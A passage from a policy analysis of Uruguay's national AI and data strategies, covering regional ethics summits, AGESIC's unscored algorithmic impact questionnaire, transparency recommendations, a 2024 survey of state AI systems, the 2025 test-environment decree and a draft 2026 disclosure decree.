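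The data strategy also has three axes and twelve lines. The first axis, governance, covers institutions, a management model, regulation and international work. The second, capacities, covers talent and infrastructure. The third, national development, covers data exchange, public sector data, open data, social welfare, research and the economy. Under the strategy, each public body should have a data director and an internal data committee, whose members would include the officials responsible for transparency, personal data and information security. The state should keep a single public catalogue describing the data it holds. The government also wants to create "data spaces", where organisations share data under agreed licences and rules, and to develop the use of synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. As in the AI strategy, the actions have no deadlines or budgets,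 and the monitoring rules are the same.

Suppose our ministry wants to train its model on ten years of past benefit applications, some of them held by another agency. The data strategy covers the steps before training. The catalogue would show what records exist, and the data committees would be the natural bodies to check their quality, including whether some groups of applicants are missing. A data space could set the terms for sharing the records, or the ministry might find that synthetic records would be enough. The AI strategy applies once the ministry starts to build the model. It calls for work to reduce bias, human supervision of the results, explanations for applicants, and a way to trace the model back to its data.

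The applicants gave their information to receive a benefit, and data protection law ties the use of personal data to the purpose for which it was collected. Training a model to pick out suspicious applications is arguably a different purpose. Neither strategy settles whether the law allows this, so the ministry would need guidance from the data protection authority.

### The Montevideo summit

While the draft AI strategy was still open for comment, AGESIC, UNESCO and CAF organised a ministerial summit on AI ethics in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024. The summit aimed to strengthen regional cooperation and promote policies in line with the UNESCO Recommendation, according to CAF's *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reported that twenty countries took part. The summit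 produced the Montevideo Declaration. Participants at Khipu, a Latin American AI meeting, had adopted a separate Montevideo Declaration on AI in March 2023.

In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), the ministers and senior officials reaffirm that AI should respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that its governance should take account of the region's own social and economic conditions. They express interest in having every country in the region complete UNESCO's readiness assessment, and emphasise that each country can set policy according to its own interests and priorities. They agree to meet every year, to make a working group on AI ethics a permanent forum, and to transfer its leadership from Chile to Uruguay.

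They also approved the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024), which has eleven products in five priority areas:

- **Governance and regulation:** an analysis of the region's AI rules, a method for designing regulation, and a subgroup on disinformation.
- **Skills and work:** a framework for AI literacy and workshops for government leaders.
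- **Vulnerable groups:** guidance on gender in public policy and a study of racism and discrimination in public security.
- **Environment:** a guide to using AI for environmental protection and disaster risk, and a study of the environmental risks of AI itself.
- **Infrastructure:** a study of the demand for high-performance computing and recommendations on data for training algorithms.

The countries gave themselves twelve months, and longer for the last item. Most of the products are studies, guides or workshops, which UNESCO and CAF could help deliver without any government changing its laws. In its national strategy, Uruguay commits to taking part in the regional work on AI's environmental risks.

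The declaration does not require any country to pass a law, create a regulator, spend money or report on its own policies. The working group was to follow up on the products twice a year, but nobody was assigned to check whether governments complied with the principles. By contrast, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature a month before the summit, binds the states that ratify it. Uruguay was an observer on the committee that drafted the convention.

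### From Santiago to Santo Domingo

The regional process began with a summit in Santiago, Chile, on 23 and 24 October 2023, which eighteen countries attended, according to La Región Hoy. The participants adopted the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) on promoting ethical AI, and the meeting led to the working group. The second summit, in Montevideo, produced the first roadmap. The third took place in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026, more than twenty months after the second, so the ministers missed their own annual schedule.

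More than 20 countries agreed on a new roadmap there, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). It covers 2026–2027, keeps the same five areas and again allows twelve months. The planned outputs include a regional group of specialists on disinformation, a playbook for responding to incidents, an open course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor at the University of the Republic who did not attend, told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the agreement. In Montevideo, by contrast, the ministers had described their roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty.

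There is little evidence that the countries carried out the first roadmap. The OECD's catalogue entry on the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories valued the roadmap's results and credited it with progress in developing regional instruments, but it does not identify any finished product. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) describes the Santiago and Montevideo declarations as foundations and the new agreement as a further step towards concrete priorities. Several of the new outputs resemble those in the 2024 roadmap, which already provided for a subgroup on disinformation, guidance on gender and a study of computing infrastructure. The countries may be building on completed work or retrying work they did not finish, and a published list of the eleven products with their completion dates would show which.

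## What has been put into practice since 2020

AGESIC published the first practical tool of the 2019 strategy, the algorithmic impact study, in November 2020, two months after it answered the consultation comments. The study was a questionnaire about an automated system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards.

### The algorithmic impact study

AGESIC's *Guía para la evaluación del Estudio de Impacto Algorítmico (EIA)* (2020) has almost fifty questions for the managers of projects that use machine learning, so the people who answer them usually want the system built.

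| Block | Questions | What AGESIC asks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 2 | What the project is for; why the team wants to automate, for instance to clear a backlog |
| Social impact | 4 | Whether scrutiny or lawsuits are likely; how the system will affect the public and staff |
| System, algorithm and type of decision | 3 | What the system can do; whether it is hard to explain; whether it affects health, money, welfare, movement or permits |
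| Effects of the decision | 6 | Whether the system replaces human judgement; how reversible and lasting the effects are |
| Data and people involved | 10 | Whether the system uses personal information; who collected the data; which outside groups will take part |
| Data quality | 8 | Whether the team tests for bias and guards against outdated data |
| Procedural fairness | 16 | Whether there is an audit trail, a list of reasons, a manual override and a way to appeal |

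Many of the questions match those in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment almost word for word. One seems to be mistranslated. The Canadian question refers to a "Gender Based Analysis Plus" of the data, which is the name of a government method, but the Uruguayan version refers to gender analysis "in addition to" the data.

AGESIC did not copy Canada's rules for using the questionnaire. Canadian federal departments must complete it before they put a system into use, and they must publish the results. The score places the system on one of four levels, with stricter duties at the higher ones. AGESIC's guide has no score, no deadline and no duty to publish the answers, and a bad result has no consequences. The guide includes three questions about whether the team will publish its work on data quality, gender and outdated data, but a team can answer "no" to all three and carry on. AGESIC only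 calls it "desirable" for everyone involved to meet afterwards and discuss the answers.

In AGESIC's *Formulario para nueva solución* (2021), one of its consultants describes a scored version, a Spanish adaptation of an algorithmic impact assessment tool that weights the answers and produces a final result. AGESIC offered it under a free software licence, but its later advice to public bodies refers them to the unscored guide.

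Cardozo reports in *Uruguay apuesta a la inteligencia artificial para mejorar la eficiencia del Estado* that UTE, the state electricity company, has a project to automate its tender documents. The answers below use this project to illustrate how the questions work. They are not UTE's own, and they assume that the system drafts the documents and an official signs them.

UTE would probably give lower costs as its motive. It would have to answer "yes" on scrutiny and lawsuits, because companies that lose a large tender often contest it. The system only assists, since an official makes the final decision, and it needs little personal information. Reversibility is harder to answer because it depends on when somebody notices a mistake. UTE can easily correct a faulty clause before the bids come in, but not after it has signed a contract.

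The questions on procedural fairness are the most useful here. Does UTE keep a record of what the system wrote and what the official changed? Can a bidder challenge a clause? If UTE answered "no" to both, its managers would learn something important about the project but could still go ahead with it.

The OECD and CAF described AGESIC's questionnaire in their 2022 review of AI in the public sectors of Latin America. AGESIC's later records of AI in the state do not show how many studies were completed, because AGESIC did not ask public bodies whether they had done one.

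### The 2024 transparency recommendations

AGESIC returned to the subject in 2024 with its access-to-information unit (UAIP) and contributions from the data protection authority (URCDP). AGESIC's *Recomendaciones sobre Transparencia Algorítmica* (2024) advises technical teams in public bodies on what to document, what to publish and how to answer requests.

The legal part is the strongest. Under the 2008 law on access to public information, all information about how public bodies use algorithms is in principle public, and anyone may request it. An agency that can't explain how its system works must give the reasons. Agencies can withhold information only after examining the particular case. To declare information reserved, they must cite one of the grounds in the law, show what harm disclosure would do and set a time limit. They must still release a public version of the rest.

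But this protection has a large gap. AGESIC accepts that a confidentiality clause between an agency and its supplier may be enough to withhold information, so an agency could create the exception itself by signing the contract. AGESIC also advises that an agency with proprietary code and personal data can be transparent by publishing a general explanation of both. This is sensible for personal data, but for code it is a retreat from the 2019 transparency principle.

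Data protection law gives more help to the applicant whom the ministry's model wrongly flagged. If an agency uses her personal data to profile her automatically, it must tell her the criteria, process and software it used. She can ask for this information and should receive it within five working days, with no extension. The law also gives people the right not to be subject to an automated system that significantly affects them.

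AGESIC asks agencies to publish information about their AI systems at two levels of detail, both voluntary. On its own website, an agency should identify each system, the problem it addresses, the process it supports, the technology it uses and the people it affects. The form for the state's AI observatory is longer and covers the training data, the code's licence, the difficulties encountered and the role of humans in the final decision. The form has no field for a link to the code, so it can't be used to count published algorithms.

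Risk assessment is also split between law and advice. A 2020 decree requires agencies to assess the data protection impact of any AI project that involves personal data. AGESIC recommends the algorithmic impact study but does not require it. Our ministry would have to examine how its model affects applicants' privacy, but it could skip the study's questions about whether they can appeal.

### How many systems the state has

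The best count of public AI systems comes from a survey that AGESIC and UAIP ran from December 2023 to May 2024. They sent a form to 60 public bodies, and 22 replied. Thirteen reported a total of 27 systems or projects, and nine said they had none, according to AGESIC's *Relevamiento de casos de uso de aplicación de inteligencia artificial*.

| | Operating | Other stages |
|---|---|---|
| AGESIC and the ministries | 3 | 4 |
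| State companies, banks and other autonomous bodies | 4 | 6 |
| Non-state public bodies | 1 | 8 |
| Departmental governments | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 19 |

The "other stages" include development, testing and abandonment. The state insurance bank had the most systems in operation, with three. Ceibal, which brings technology into schools, had the most projects overall, one in operation and seven at other stages.

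The true number was almost certainly higher. AGESIC told agencies to report only projects that had a defined problem to solve and were in their strategic plans, and 38 bodies did not answer. The bodies that answered do not appear to include BPS, the social security bank, or the ministries of the interior and social development, where a citizen is most likely to meet an automated decision about a benefit or a police matter. Some replies also came from a single office. The economy ministry's "none" came from its lottery directorate, which may not know what the rest of the ministry uses.

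The reply from ANTEL, the state telecommunications company, is the clearest sign of undercounting. ANTEL reported one project and no AI systems in operation, although one of its engineers had said in 2023 that it already had AI systems for scoring customers. These systems may be missing from the count because ANTEL left them out of its strategic plan, or because the person who filled in the form did not regard them as AI.

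A person took part in the final decision in 18 of the 27 cases, usually with the system's result as an input, and nobody did in the other nine. AGESIC did not say which nine these were. Some may have involved little risk, since eight of the 27 cases included chatbots or other help with interaction, where the "final decision" may be no more than an answer to a question. A breakdown by what each system decides would make the figure much more informative. The national strategy has since made human supervision part of its principles, and a new survey could show whether the nine cases have changed.

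Agencies named poor data, staff resistance to change, personnel shortages and missing infrastructure among their most frequent difficulties. They also cited confidentiality and existing rules. All 27 projects had computing specialists on their teams, and 22 also had people who knew the subject or the administrative process.

AGESIC intended the survey as the starting point for the observatory and promised periodic updates. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Observatory* (2025), lists the observatory's dates as 2022 to 2024 and its status as "Inactive – initiative complete". The status probably means that AGESIC had fulfilled its commitment under the open government plan, since the national strategy calls for the observatory's further development. But a register of systems is useful only while somebody keeps it current, and the 2024 figures are already old for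 such a fast-changing field.

Progress on training is harder to judge because the survey did not cover it. The 2019 target was to train 100% of central administration bodies. The reported difficulties included a shortage of staff, which suggests that training was still needed. AGESIC also worked with the Inter-American Development Bank under fAIr LAC, the bank's programme for the responsible use of AI in the region.

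### The strategy under a new government

Yamandú Orsi became president in March 2025, less than four months after the approval of the national strategy. His government kept it. In December 2025, Orsi and his ministers issued a decree on controlled test environments, which are temporary arrangements for trying out new technology under supervision and, where necessary, under relaxed rules. The strategy had planned such trials, and Article 75 of the 2023 law required AGESIC to propose the regulations. In the decree, Presidencia de Uruguay (2025) sets out the procedure:

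1. A public body proposes a test environment. Companies, universities and civil society groups can suggest one, but they need the backing of the public body responsible for the matter.
2. A technical committee examines the legal analysis, the technical details and the conditions for taking part. It has 60 working days, and can take 30 more if it gives reasons.
3. If the test needs an exception to a rule, the body with authority over that rule must grant it.
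4. AGESIC approves the environment, but only with a favourable report from the committee.
5. Participants submit their projects with an estimate of the harm they might cause, the options for compensation and, where relevant, a data protection assessment.
6. The test runs for at most two years.

An exception cannot override a law or the constitution, so a company couldn't use one to avoid complying with data protection law. Projects are public, except for information the access law allows agencies to withhold. AGESIC must publish a list of every initiative the committee has assessed, including its results. These rules are binding and much more exact than anything in the two strategies.

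The decree also covers the data spaces planned in the data strategy. Any proposal to use personal information needs a favourable opinion from the data protection authority. If our ministry wanted to get another agency's benefit records for its model through a data space, the authority would therefore have to consider whether the new use is lawful, which the strategies left open.

The government's most visible practical project is the AI for Good laboratory, which it runs with Microsoft. *Gobierno uruguayo desarrolla ocho proyectos de inteligencia artificial* (Barrios, 2026) reports that the laboratory took on eight projects in its first six months and finished three, with the other five due by the end of October. The target is 16 projects a year for three years, so the laboratory was on pace if unfinished projects count, but had completed only three of the eight due by the half-year. Lucila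 Arboleya, head of the state-backed technological laboratory LATU, called the eight projects "an important message" because they showed progress.

The count is also a poor measure of benefits, because a completed system might save an agency hundreds of hours or sit unused. The laboratory's projects include pest detection, document processing and administrative procedures. Cardozo puts the funding at US$400,000 a year, plus credits for cloud computing. That is about US$25,000 for each of 16 projects, enough for a small tool or a prototype. If an agency builds a system using free credits, changing supplier may be expensive when the credits run out.

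In September 2026 the government launched a larger project, a National AI Centre, with a loan of US$10 million, 25 times the laboratory's annual funding. Both projects fit the strategy's lines of action, which called for research centres and the planned adoption of AI in public management, but those lines are broad enough to fit many other projects too. The test environments are the most closely linked to a specific planned action.

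Outside reviewers have so far judged plans more than results. Open Government Partnership's *Revisión del plan de acción del IRM* (2026) examined the 41 commitments in Uruguay's open government plan for 2025–2029 and found that seven, including the one on "democratic digital governance", had the potential for substantial results. The version published in August 2026 was still open for public comment.

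### The draft decree of November 2026

By late November 2026 the government was preparing a second decree, on the use of AI in public administration. The state would have to disclose when it uses AI, according to Caras y Caretas' *El Estado deberá decir cuándo usa inteligencia artificial*. Magni (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Orsi firmará decreto para regular uso de la inteligencia artificial*, that AGESIC would open channels for questions and complaints about this use.

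Magni reported in a headline that Orsi "will sign" the decree. A day later, AGESIC was still working on the proposal and planned to send it to the executive, according to la diaria's *Agesic prepara reglas para el uso de inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (2026). The decree was therefore still a draft, and its duties could change before it was signed.

Seven years on, the decree would turn the 2019 principle of disclosing AI use into an obligation. The complaints channel is newer, and it would help our applicant, who until now has had to find out for herself which office is responsible for the model that flagged her.

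The decree's effect depends on which bodies it covers. The government can bind its ministries by decree, but state companies and banks have more autonomy. In the 2024 survey, five of the eight systems in operation belonged to bodies outside the central administration, so a decree that applied only to ministries would leave out most of the systems then known to be in use.

### Binding rules or guidance first

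The economic columnist Pablo da Rocha titled his October 2026 column for la diaria "regulate before depending". He observed that the debate usually begins with a promise that Uruguay must adopt AI, train workers and support its companies, whereas his title puts regulation first. Rules are easier to impose before an agency has rebuilt a service around one supplier's system. Dependence is a practical concern because the laboratory relies on cloud credits.

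AGESIC has mostly started with guidance. It called its 2024 recommendations "an initial and significant step" and described algorithmic transparency as a continuous process. This approach has some merit, because agencies told AGESIC that they lacked good data, staff and infrastructure, which a decree would not provide. More rules without a practical guide could well lead to forms that nobody reads, since some officials admitted in 2023 that they did not know the existing rules.

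After four years of guidance, AGESIC still had an incomplete list of systems and no record of who had used its impact study. More than half of the bodies it surveyed did not reply. Guidance can help an agency that wants to be open about its systems, but it has no effect on one that does not respond. A duty to disclose is also among the easiest rules to comply with, so scarce resources are a weak argument against it. They are a stronger argument against compulsory audits or a full impact study for every chatbot.

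Orsi wants both regulation and growth. In New York on 22 September 2026, he proposed promoting Uruguay as "a trusted regional hub" for developing, testing and scaling AI, according to la diaria's *Orsi participó en evento sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). At the same event he said, "We want regulation that protects rights." The two aims are compatible if companies and foreign customers value trust, and the word "trusted" suggests that Orsi is counting on this. They conflict when a company would come to Uruguay only for lighter rules. The 2025 decree handles this conflict fairly well by offering temporary exceptions within the law and requiring participants to consider compensation for harm, but it does not accommodate companies that want permanent exceptions.

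The dispute over supervision is mainly about AGESIC's double role. AGESIC promotes AI in the state, writes the guidance and runs its own systems. In the 2024 survey, it reported two in operation and one at another stage. It chairs the committee that evaluates test environments and then approves them. Under the draft decree, it would also receive complaints, including those about its own systems.

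The two units that might act as a check are also inside the agency. A March 2026 resolution by the Ministerio de Educación y Cultura (2026) describes UAIP as a body of AGESIC and notes that the executive branch appoints two of the three members of its council. By law, AGESIC's executive director holds the third seat. The appointees must have backgrounds that ensure their independence, which is some protection, but they would still be judging an agency whose director sits on the council with them.

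Keeping this work in one body has advantages in a small country. Few people in Uruguay's public sector understand both machine learning and data protection law, and separate bodies would compete for them. The data protection authority also has real power under the present arrangement, because no data space can use personal information without its approval.

A 2026 bill would move both units out of AGESIC. This would remove the most obvious conflict, but the units would need new premises, staff and budgets. Another conflict would remain unless the government also changed its draft decree, under which complaints about AI would go to AGESIC.
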